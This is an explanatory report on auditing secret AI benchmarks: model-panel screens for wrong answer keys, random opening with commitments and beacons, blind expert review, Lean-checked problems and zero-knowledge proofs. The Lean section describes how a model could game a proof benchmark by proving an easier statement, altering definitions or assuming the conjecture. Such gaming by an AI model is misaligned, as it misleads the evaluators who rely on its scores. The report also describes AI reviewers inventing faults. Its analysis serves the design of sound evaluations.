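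Marks on any two items should therefore rise and fall together, since the same ability drives both, and marks on each item should rise with the total score. The team uses three signals to find items that break these rules. One is the correlation between an item's marks and the models' total scores. Suppose five models score 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 95% overall. If only the top three pass an item, the correlation is 0.88. If only the bottom two pass it, the correlation is −0.88, and an expert should look at the item. The other two signals measure how well the item's marks agree with those on each of the other items.

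The team tried this on nine benchmarks, with experts reading the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 84% of the 50 were faulty. On GSM8K, the signals found many of the known faults early and fewer later, and each signal found some that the others missed. In a benchmark of Thai examinations, a native speaker who checked the flagged items found that scanning software had confused the Thai numerals for seven and three, which look alike. Stanford AI Lab also describes questions in that benchmark that expect the candidate to share Thai social norms. An expert from outside Thailand might not have noticed either fault.

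Land and Bikel also tested a simpler approach, ranking items by a correlation much like the Stanford one. Of the top 100 items, 98% had wrong keys, the same as with their curves. Of the top 200, 88% had wrong keys, compared with 95% using the curves. Someone with time to read 100 items might as well use the correlation, which takes minutes to compute.

Both methods fail when an item tests a skill that doesn't rise with general ability. Truong's team shows that the correlation can then be negative even though the key is right. This could happen with a cyberattack item that models with strong safety training refuse to answer, because the best models would lose the mark and some weaker ones would earn it. A government that screens a test of dangerous abilities should therefore count refusals separately.

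### When the models are wrong together

Strong models agree partly because they learned from much the same text, but all these screens rely on them agreeing because they are right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measures this with three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models both missed the reference answer, they picked the same option 64–74% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 26%. Some of that agreement must come from wrong keys, since two models that both answer correctly will both differ from a wrong key, so the share of shared mistakes is lower. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key.

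Shared mistakes become more common as the questions get harder. For *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), researchers collected eight answers to each question in several medical benchmarks, apparently from one model at a time. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the key 13% of the time on MedQA (American licensing questions), 22% on MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams), and 79% on MedXpertQA (questions for specialists).

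A consensus screen would be of little use on MedXpertQA. The eight answers were unanimous on 29% of its questions, and the screen would flag 79% of those, or 23% of the benchmark. If 10% of the keys were wrong and the screen caught every one, only about 44% of the flagged keys would be wrong. On MMLU, by contrast, Yue and Vance's screen flagged 1.3% of the items and was nearly always right.

*The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch puzzles in which the solver must find one word that fits three clues, reports an even lower figure. Its builders reviewed all 532 rejected answers that appeared at least six times in their experiments and found that only three should have been accepted. Six repetitions across many runs is a much weaker test than unanimity, but the result suggests that loosening the rule a lot to raise recall could produce many false alarms.

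In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers never all gave the same wrong answer on 530 mathematics problems, but they all gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. Two of the six were grading faults, such as a grader rejecting "1, 2, and 4" because the key had "1, 2, 4". The other four came from habits the models shared. In one, all four models gave an energy as 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the question should have specified the units. In another, the models named the right molecule but left out the labels for its three-dimensional arrangement, which the key required.

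If a question is too hard for every model and they all guess, strong and weak models score about the same and no screen flags it. But if it has a tempting wrong option, weak models guess and strong ones choose that option, which looks the same as a wrong key. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, and they think this is why. They treated every GPQA key as correct for scoring because they couldn't judge the questions. But Epoch estimates that about 8% of Diamond may be invalid, so some of the six may be real errors.

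*Unanimously Wrong* reports an experiment that suggests a way to separate shared mistakes from correct answers. The researchers searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, showed it to the model and asked again. The majority answer changed for 14–27% of the wrong answers but only 3–6% of the right ones. Merely telling the model to argue the other side changed none of 746 unanimous answers. A flagged key therefore deserves more of an expert's time if the model's answer stays the same after it sees counter-evidence, though most of the wrong answers also stayed the same.

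### AI reviewers that read the key

A screen only flags suspicious items. An AI model can also read the question and the reference answer and identify what is wrong, as in the AI-assisted review that led Epoch to correct FrontierMath. The Stanford team gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the official answer and several models' responses, and asked it to label the item valid or invalid and give a reason. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, o1 was right about 98% of the items it labeled invalid. Nearly all the faults there were grading faults, which are easy to spot by comparing the answers, so the figure is a poor guide to how well o1 would judge a doubtful answer in virology.

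One mistake AI reviewers make is to defer to the key, as Yeadon's team found when models checked physics solutions. An AI reviewer should therefore answer the question before it sees the reference answer, as a human reviewer should.

An AI reviewer can also invent faults. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at several of them in papers that he knew (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026). Many were the AI's own mistakes. The first on the list accused a 2015 paper of overstating how well its simulations matched observations, but Torrey thought the paper's wording was generous and had evidence behind it. The 872 errors came from a close reading of 659 papers, and a rate of more than one major error per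 paper ought to make people suspect the reviewer. Papers are harder to judge than answer keys, since a key is one short answer and a paper makes many hedged claims. But if experts have to correct the reviewer's mistakes, as Durrett says happened here, the review hasn't saved them any work.

### Running the screen inside an enclave

The methods so far require the models to see the questions and a program to mark their answers against the key. For a secret benchmark, the questions and the key can stay in an enclave. The two sides would first agree on a list of models, the prompt, the rule for flagging suspect keys, and the numbers the enclave may release. The evaluator would then load the questions and the key it has committed to, the models would answer, and the program would count the flags. Only the released numbers would remain after the enclave shuts down.

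Choosing the models takes the most thought. The panel must include weak and strong models that differ from one another, since a dozen versions of one model provide little more information than one. Land and Bikel dropped any model whose marks correlated too closely with another's. They also tested smaller panels, and the table gives the share of wrong keys among each method's top 100 items.

| Models in the panel | Curve fitting | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
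|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

About 30 models seem to be enough, and with fewer than 15 there's no reason to fit curves. The smallest panel has only seven models, so its last figure is for disagreement among all seven. The shares are for the top 100 of about 19,000 items. A secret test of 300 questions might contain only 15 wrong keys, so its shares will be lower.

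Open-weight models are the natural choice for a panel, because both sides can download the same files and the enclave can check their hashes. They also avoid a further negotiation over a third party's weights. The largest ones are hard to run, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters and wouldn't fit on the single processor that AVERI used in its pilot. A panel without the strongest models will miss errors in the hardest questions, which only those models can answer correctly.

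Two rival states would each have reasons to influence which models are on the panel. An evaluator that wanted its key to look clean could propose weak models, which seldom agree on an answer. It could also add a model trained on the key, and that one model would block every unanimous flag. A tested state could propose close relatives of its own model, whose answers would differ from the key on the same items that its model fails. It helps to let each side name half the panel and to require that every model was public before the evaluator wrote its questions, so that none can have trained on them. The panel should exclude the tested model. It should also exclude any models the evaluator used to pick hard questions, because the evaluator chose items that those models fail.

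The enclave can send the item numbers of the flagged questions to the evaluator, who already has the key and whose specialists can then reread those items. The tested state gets only the number of flags. For a test of 300 items, a count from 0 to 300 carries at most about 8 bits of information, too little to reveal any question. Repeated runs would leak more. If someone reruns the screen with one question removed and the count drops by one, they know that question was flagged. The two sides should therefore fix the number of runs in advance.

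The number of wrong keys can be estimated by multiplying the number of flagged items by the screen's precision and dividing by its recall. If the strict 12-model rule flags 6 of 300 secret items, the estimate using the MMLU figures (91% precision and 40% recall) is about 14 wrong keys, or 4.6%. The precision and recall would have to come from a similar benchmark, however, and both would be much lower for very hard questions. One way to measure them is to run the same panel on a public benchmark with known errors, but the models may have memorised that benchmark's wrong answers. The measured recall would then be too low, and the estimated error rate for the secret key too high.

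A screen that flags nothing may still have missed many wrong keys. If it catches 40% of wrong keys, a 300-item test with six of them will still produce no flags about 5% of the time, so zero flags would let the tested state assume an error rate of 2% or less. If the questions are so hard that the screen catches only 10%, a test with 28 wrong keys, more than 9% of the total, would produce no flags about as often.

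## Having outsiders check a random sample of the key

A panel of models can flag suspect answers, but it can't show that a key is correct. An evaluator can offer better evidence by giving up the secrecy of a random sample of items and having outside experts check those items and their answers for faults. The fault rate the experts find is an estimate of the rate among the items that stay secret.

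Rajore and colleagues described an audit of this kind in 2024. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) included random opening in PeerBench, a prototype testing platform that many institutions run together. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presented NoCherry, a protocol that keeps the evaluator from rigging the draw.

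### Opening items, step by step

The evaluator first commits to each item separately, because it could only open a commitment to the whole file all at once. For each item, it hashes the question and reference answer together with a new random number.

A Merkle tree condenses all these hashes into one. *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, defines a version in which each item's hash also covers its position in the list, so nobody can swap two items later. The evaluator hashes the item hashes together in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash, the root, is left. It publishes only the root. To open an item, it hands over the item, its random number and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The reader recomputes the path upwards and checks that it ends at the published root. For 400 items the path has nine hashes, and it discloses nothing about the other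 399 items. A test that small could also be checked without a tree. NoCherry publishes the whole list of hashes, at about 67 bytes per item, and leaves the tree for future work.

Rajore and colleagues let the auditor randomly pick which items to check. This satisfies the auditor, but a third country can't tell whether the auditor and the evaluator colluded. NoCherry takes its random numbers from a beacon, a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds. The evaluator first registers its list of hashes with several independent servers, and a beacon value published later decides which items it must open. Anyone can check the selection afterwards. The draw is fair unless enough beacon operators collude to control the value or every server misreports the registration time. Two rival states could each run a server, so that each has one it trusts.

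A dishonest evaluator could still register the same items several times in a different order, wait for the draws and show only the best one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are opened, five hidden attempts raise the chance of avoiding every bad item from 35% to 88%. They propose that both sides agree on a name for the audit beforehand. An honest server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the other side asks the servers directly what they hold, so the evaluator can't hide a bad draw. An item that the evaluator refuses to open counts as a failure.

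The reviewers then check that each opened item matches its hash and decide whether the answer is right. If the evaluator has committed to each question and its answer separately, it can open the question first and open the answer only after the reviewers have written down their own.

The evaluator retires the opened items because they are no longer secret. PeerBench publishes its retired items, which lets the public check the reviewers' work. The enclave then grades the model on all the remaining items in the committed list. If the evaluator could choose among them, it could grade the model on a set that the reviewers had not sampled from.

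NoCherry has run only on a local testbed. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use it next for a video benchmark whose test cases several institutions hold privately.

### What 60 opened items can show

Suppose a test has 400 items and the evaluator opens 60 of them. If *k* of the 400 have a wrong key, the chance that the draw misses all of them is

C(400 − k, 60) / C(400, 60)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Karamuk and colleagues give the general formula. The figures for a 400-item test below are fresh calculations, not results from a published audit, and they assume for now that reviewers spot every wrong key.

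If 20 keys are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 3.6%. With 18 wrong keys, it is 5.0%. A clean sample therefore gives 95% confidence that at most 18 of the 400 keys (4.5%) are wrong. None of those 18 would be among the opened items, so they could make up 5.3% of the 340 that the enclave grades on.

| Items opened, all sound | Items left for grading | Highest error rate still plausible among those left | Margin of error on a score of 70% |
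|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 370 | 9.7% | 4.7 points |
| 60 | 340 | 5.3% | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 300 | 3.3% | 5.2 points |
| 200 | 200 | 2.0% | 6.4 points |
| 300 | 100 | 2.0% | 9.0 points |

Opening the first 60 items gives most of the improvement in the bound on the key's error rate and reduces precision very little. Opening 300 gives no better bound than opening 200, because it leaves only 100 questions, and two wrong keys among them are already a 2% error rate.

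Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes a random sample of about 300 items with no errors, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. That figure assumes a very large set of questions. A 400-item test is too small to show this for the questions left unopened. To show it for 400 graded questions, an evaluator would have to write about 850 and open about 450.

If the reviewers find three wrong keys among the 60, the best estimate of ε is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14%. A model that scored 70% on a four-option test would then have a true accuracy of about 73%, with a range of 71% to 80% across the interval for ε. If a government requires safeguards from 80%, the top of that range just reaches the threshold. This is still much better than having no audit, because the starting range for ε on original questions by specialists was 15% to 45%, which would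 have put the model at 81% or more.

The evaluator loses no precision by running the test first and opening the sample afterwards, because all 400 items then count towards the score. The opened items can't be used in future tests. But a tested state that has seen a bad result has a reason to find fault with the key. The enclave can remove that motive by withholding the score until the review is over.

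### How many faults the reviewers miss

Finding no errors in a sample is weak evidence that the key is correct unless the reviewers can recognise wrong answers. The second review of FrontierMath reported by Besiroglu and colleagues caught only about one in eight flaws, if it defined a flaw the same way as Epoch AI's later audit.

To correct for this, we can reuse the equation that covered the FrontierMath and GPQA estimates, where *d* is the share of all items that reviewers flag, *s* the share of flawed items that they flag, and *f* the share of sound items that they flag by mistake:

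d = sε + f(1 − ε)

Solving for the true error rate gives

ε = (d − f) / (s − f)

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. The table applies it to a case where reviewers flag three of 60 items, an observed rate of 5%.

| Share of flaws the reviewers catch | Error rate if they never flag a sound item | Error rate if they wrongly flag 2% of sound items |
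|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 12.5% | 40% | 29% |

A sample in which reviewers find no flaws needs the same correction. If reviewers typically catch half the flaws, 60 clean items rule out only error rates above about 10%. If they catch one flaw in eight, the bound is close to 40%.

So an auditor needs to know *s* and *f*, and can measure them by planting errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a journal gave 607 of its reviewers reports of medical trials to which it had added nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6, or 29%. In a key audit, a neutral party could mix items whose answers it had deliberately altered into the opened sample. If reviewers caught 14 of 20, the estimate of *s* would be 70%, with an interval from about 46% to 88%.

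An estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch would probably be too high if it were based on planted errors. The person who plants an error picks something that is definitely wrong, whereas the specialist who wrote the question, and anyone who checked it, already missed the natural errors. Planted errors would still expose a reviewer who approves everything.

The auditor also has to measure *f* on enough sound items. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier validation study, the test had caught 94% of infections and wrongly flagged 3% of uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that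 uncertainty comes from the validation study having only 32 uninfected people. Key errors may be about as rare as HIV was in this group, so a few false alarms could account for all the errors the reviewers report.

How reliably reviewers judge also depends on what they are asked to decide. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark on the mathematics of wireless networks, had five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers screen its questions. Pairs of them agreed only 64% of the time on whether a question was good enough to include, and Cohen's kappa was 0.16, barely better than chance. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts each judged about 5% of the material without seeing the reference answers. The experts in each pair agreed about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. They had the complete files and the rules to apply,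 and they gave yes-or-no judgements. Reviewers of a secret key will probably be more reliable if they have to say whether an answer is correct and cite the evidence than if they rate the item's quality.

### Answering the questions blind

Blind re-answering can check a key without showing it to anyone. The experts see only the questions and enter their answers into the enclave, which compares them with the committed key and reports the number of mismatches.

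The mismatch rate mostly reflects the experts' own mistakes. Suppose they choose the right answer 65% of the time, which is how often GPQA's specialists matched its key, and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The experts miss 35% of the questions that are keyed correctly, or about 33% of the whole test. They also disagree with nearly all of the wrong answers in the key, which adds about 5%. The enclave therefore reports mismatches on about 38% of the questions, but only about one in eight of those is an error in the key.

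The mismatch rate can't be corrected precisely either. Even a perfect key would have produced mismatches on 35% of the items, and a 5% error rate in the key changes that by only about three percentage points. Chance alone can change it by 12 points in either direction with 60 questions, and by about five with 400. Someone therefore has to review each mismatch, which means revealing the key's answers to those items.

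Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) had two outside experts answer a random sample of 320 questions blind from *MuseBench*, a benchmark about artistic intent in films, paintings, stage shows and games. The experts matched the key on 86.6% and 84.4% of the questions. Adjudication upheld 303 of the key's answers and changed 17, or 5.3%. Counting all of either expert's disagreements as errors in the key would have overestimated the error rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

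A panel produces fewer false alarms than a single checker. In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions about molecules and reactions before reading the evidence from the source papers. The chemists chose the reference answer 73.3% of the time on average, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94% of the questions. An average chemist would have disputed about 160 questions, while the majority rule leaves 36 in dispute. The questions had already passed an AI judge, so the key may have had unusually few errors. A majority can also endorse a wrong answer if most of the panel takes the same tempting shortcut as the question's author.

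An enclave could identify only the items on which most of the panel disagrees with the key. Adjudicators would then see the two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the key, so they couldn't defer to it.

Having reviewers answer questions without seeing the key works poorly on the hardest questions. In a competition reported in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of a small selection of problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Experts like these would fail to match even a perfect key on about four problems in five. For such questions, reviewers have to read the written solution and check each step, although FrontierMath's second reviewers probably missed so many errors because they worked this way.

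Hiding the key from the experts also protects the test less than it seems to, because the experts still read the questions, and a good expert's answers usually match the key. If they pass the questions to the developer being tested, the test is contaminated even though nobody has seen the key.

### Review in a closed room

The evaluator can instead show the items only to people both sides trust not to pass them on. PeerBench's reviewers see small random portions of the live tests in a form they can't copy, such as images. At least three reviewers score each test, and the platform publishes the full test after retiring it. Wohnig and colleagues also want an examining board with rotating members from many institutions, and suggest that a neutral body such as MLCommons or the US standards agency NIST could host the tests. NIST would not be neutral if the United States were one of the two states.

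Several benchmarks already restrict access in similar ways. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons had AILuminate's prompts written under strict non-disclosure rules and didn't share them widely even with its own working groups. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's hardest tier had to sign an agreement before taking part, and few people in the world could write such problems, let alone answer them. This makes closed review difficult too, because the few people who can check the hardest questions may well work for an AI developer or advise one.

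Cleared experts from the two states would have opposite biases. The tested state's experts gain from finding errors, so their *f* may be high, and the evaluator's experts gain from finding none, so their *s* may be low. Planted errors and planted sound items can be used to measure *f* and *s* for each group.

A third state's experts have less reason to favor either side. A body like Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which has already tested a Google model with its own private prompts, could do the check. But the third state would learn the questions, and if it has its own AI developers, they could train models on the test. It would also need specialists in every subject the test covers, and many countries that are neutral enough will not have them.

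A random draw is also useful in the closed room. If the beacon selects 60 of the 400 items, the reviewers never see the other 340, so a leak from them can compromise only the 60 they read.

| Method | Who reads the questions | Who reads the reference answers | Items spent, of 400 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 60 random items | Everyone, eventually | Everyone, eventually | 60 | Reviewers may miss flaws |
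| Experts answer all items blind, and the enclave reports a count | The experts | Nobody | None, unless an expert talks | The count mostly reflects the experts' own mistakes |
| A blind panel answers all items, and adjudicators settle the disputes | The panel | The adjudicators, for disputed items | About 24, at the rate in ChemExplain | Many hours of expert time |
| Cleared reviewers read 60 random items in a closed room | The reviewers | The reviewers | None, unless a reviewer talks | Outsiders have to trust the reviewers |

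Replacing questions that an audit has disclosed is fairly cheap at GPQA's prices. Its builders paid specialists nearly $100 an hour and needed about two hours of paid time per question, so replacing 60 questions would cost about $12,000. Having eight specialists answer the same 60 questions blind, at 15 minutes each, would cost about as much. For problems that take a day to solve, having one specialist answer 60 would cost about $48,000. Auditors may run out of specialists before they run out of money, and every audit of the same test uses up more specialists. Repeated audits also disclose a growing share of the questions.

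For most tests, the best use of effort is probably to reveal about 60 items after the test has run, have a few specialists answer them without seeing the key, and resolve the disagreements. This shows the tested state what the evaluator's questions look like, but only after those questions can no longer help the tested model.

### Questions too dangerous to open

Some items can't go to the tested state or the public at all, such as a question about making a pathogen spread more easily. If an evaluator drew the sample first and then held back whatever looked too sensitive, it could hide its worst items by calling them dangerous. Under NoCherry's rule, each withheld item counts as a failure, so withholding ten of 60 drawn items would give an observed error rate of at least one in six.

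The evaluator therefore has to sort its items into an open group and a restricted group before it commits to them, and the auditors have to sample each group separately. A low error rate among harmless questions is weak evidence that the dangerous ones are correct. In MMLU, for example, the error rate among sampled virology questions was nearly nine times the rate for the benchmark as a whole.

Sampling two groups separately takes more items than sampling one. With a single set of 400 items, finding no errors in a random sample of 55 is enough to rule out an error rate of 5% or more. If 100 of the 400 are restricted, the same assurance for each group takes 54 of the 300 open items and 45 of the 100 restricted ones, or 99 in all. Only cleared reviewers would read the 45 restricted items, in a closed room, and they would report only the number of errors. The reviewers should already work with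 such material, so that the review doesn't give dangerous knowledge to anyone new.

Two rival states may not agree on any such reviewers. The evaluator could then ask the writers of the restricted questions to write harmless ones in the same field and under the same rules, and let outsiders check a sample of those. If many of the harmless questions had wrong keys, many of the restricted ones probably would too. Finding few errors would be weaker evidence, because the writers would know which questions outsiders were going to read and could take more care over them. A panel of models in an enclave could also screen the restricted questions without showing them to anyone, though it would miss many errors. If neither method is possible, the tested state has no good reason to change its initial estimate of the restricted questions' error rate.

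## Replacing the answer key with a check that anyone can inspect

Every audit described so far ends with a person or a model deciding whether a reference answer is right. For some questions, a short program can check a model's answer directly. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone can multiply a model's two numbers and see whether the result is 8,051. The evaluator doesn't need a reference answer, so the item can't have a wrong key.

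A check that anyone can inspect can replace the answer key when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but today's computers can't recover the primes from the product. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of 50 unsolved problems of this kind. For each problem, a model must produce something like a graph or a polynomial with a given property, and a program written for that problem tests it.

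These programs can be faulty too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Epoch removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their programs wouldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so a model can't earn the mark on those. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, when someone proves that a problem has no solution, Epoch will count it as solved by AI if an AI did most of the work, and drop it if people did.

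### Sixty-eight open problems and no key

Most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement, which no short calculation can confirm. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All of them were open in August 2026, so nobody had an answer key. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the benchmark can include conjectures that turn out to be false.

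A model could cheat by proving an easier statement, changing a definition so that the conjecture became trivial, or adding the conjecture as an assumption. Epoch guards against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to Epoch's copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It then reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Everyone still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in. Epoch assumes that Lean has bugs but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

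In the first test, with a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them by proofs among the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. Publishing the questions gives away no answers until someone solves them. Epoch's remedy is to drop the problems solved before a new model's training data ends and compare models on the rest.

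Scores on a Lean benchmark can also be too low. A model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, because the argument relies on earlier results that nobody has put into Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches the problem Erdős posed. Volunteers and staff had already written 50 of the 68 statements for Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch had an AI write the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, reviewed each one. At the launch, Epoch warned that errors might remain and said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

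Translating a problem into a formal statement sometimes requires choosing between definitions. Erdős's problem 741 uses the word "density", which mathematicians define in several ways. An AI agent working in Lean disproved the problem's claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third. The agent resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the problems as unambiguously resolved.

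*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) is evidence that mistranslation is common when AI translates problems into Lean. It considers a system that reads 488 competition problems written in ordinary language, translates each into Lean and proves it, earning credit only if the Lean statement matches the original. With the best models of the time, the system could get about 36% right. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which together would give about 67%. Much of the gap is probably due to statements that Lean accepts but that differ in meaning from the original.

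People tend to notice when a mistranslation makes a public problem too easy, because someone finds a suspiciously short proof. A mistranslation that makes the problem too hard can go unnoticed, since failing a faulty problem looks the same as failing a difficult one. Even so, checking a Lean statement is much less work than checking a reference answer, because the reviewer only has to compare a few lines with the question, without solving it.

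### Showing that a hidden answer passes

An evaluator may want to convince a rival that a checkable question can be solved while keeping the answer secret. A commitment fixes the answer, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed answer passes a public check. For the question about 8,051, the evaluator can commit to the factors 83 and 97, then prove that the committed numbers multiply to 8,051 without revealing them.

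The two sides first agree on a program. It reads three secret inputs: two numbers and the random number used in the commitment. It stops with an error if either of the two numbers is 1. Otherwise it publishes their product and a hash of all three inputs. The evaluator runs this program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. Each instruction changes the machine's memory in a fixed way, so the zkVM can express the whole run as a list of equations and prove that some set of secret inputs satisfies them all. RISC Zero's *Hello World*, an introduction to one zkVM, uses almost the same example.

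The rival receives the proof, the product and the hash. It checks that the proof belongs to the agreed program, that the product is 8,051 and that the hash is the one the evaluator committed to earlier. It now knows that the committed file contains two factors of 8,051, but learns nothing else about them from the proof. In this case, anyone can work out the factors from the question with a calculator. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* that no cryptography helps if the public part of a problem determines the secret part. A real item would need a number with hundreds of digits.

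A bug in the program can also let a wrong answer pass. Suppose the program stores the product as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. When a product is larger, the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 4,294,967,296. An evaluator without a real answer could enter 3 and 1,431,658,449, whose product is 4,294,975,347. The remainder is 8,051, so the program would accept 3 as a factor of 8,051 and the zkVM would produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the program has to stop when a product is too large.

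The evaluator could also hide the question by making 8,051 a fourth secret input and publishing only its hash. The rival would then learn that the hidden question has a correct answer, but not that it is worth asking. "Find the factors of 6" would pass, so the program would also have to require factors of, say, 300 digits. It is hard to think of a similar rule for theorems, so a hidden Lean theorem could be as trivial as 1 + 1 = 2.

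### How much these proofs can handle

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system for proving in zero knowledge that someone has a Lean proof. It could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library within 4.5 minutes each, but only 14.1% of those in its mathematical library. In *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an existing Lean checker inside a zkVM to cover the whole language. They tried it on three very simple theorems.

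Berrang and colleagues developed a method for proving that a secret program meets a public specification, such as "the connection attempt always ends eventually". They measure a program's size in states, which are the combinations of values its variables can take. For programs of any structure, the method handled about 4,000 states in two hours. For programs built from simple linear rules, it reached about two million, which is still only as many states as 21 bits of memory can represent.

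| What the proof shows | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has a Lean proof that n + m = m + n | 16 minutes | 0.28 seconds |
| A secret model of a connection protocol (about 33,000 states) meets its specification | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| A secret model of a network address protocol (about 114,000 states) meets its specification | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

Lean itself checks the proof in the first row in 2.6 thousandths of a second. About 14 of the 16 minutes go to the last stage, which adds the zero-knowledge property and should take about as long for a large theorem as for a small one. The remaining time grows with the size of the theorem, and a proof of a million lines is probably far too large for this method. An enclave could run the same check on a committed answer at close to normal speed, so zero-knowledge proofs are mainly worth the extra time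 when the two sides can't agree on a chip manufacturer to trust.

### A forged proof

Google's quantum computing team used a zero-knowledge proof of this kind in March 2026. The team had designed a quantum circuit, a sequence of operations for a quantum computer, that would make the cryptography behind Bitcoin easier to break, and it didn't want to give the design to attackers. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the team published a hash of the circuit and a proof that the circuit gave the right result on 9,024 test inputs.

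The test inputs were derived from the circuit itself, so the team couldn't choose easy ones. But it could have altered a bad circuit slightly, drawn new inputs and tried again until one version passed. It therefore needed thousands of tests, whereas an auditor who draws a sample once needs only about 300 clean items. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have about a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing all 9,024 tests, which is too small for any feasible number of retries to overcome. The proof shows that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. That is enough for Google's purpose, but a reference answer that must always be right would need a stronger check.

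Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits forged a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a proof that Google's original software accepted, for a circuit with fewer than half as many operations as Google's and none of the most resource-intensive kind. No quantum computer could run the circuit. Google's program didn't check the codes that identify each operation, so an invalid code could make it perform a resource-intensive operation without counting it. The program also let an operation overwrite its own input, which erases information in a way that quantum circuits can't.

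Google fixed the program, and Google's scientific claims stand. By June, other researchers had reproduced and improved on the hidden circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to compilers, programming languages and cryptographers. But Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program. It found them within two weeks, while the errors in FrontierMath's secret key remained for well over a year.

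### What OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks

Lean uses one checker for every problem, and thousands of people depend on it. In most coding benchmarks, each task has its own hidden tests, which can be wrong just as a reference answer can.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which requires a model to fix a real bug reported in an open-source Python project. Three engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

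That percentage applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Probably few of those have tests that reject correct code, since o3 passed them consistently, but many could have tests that accept incorrect code.

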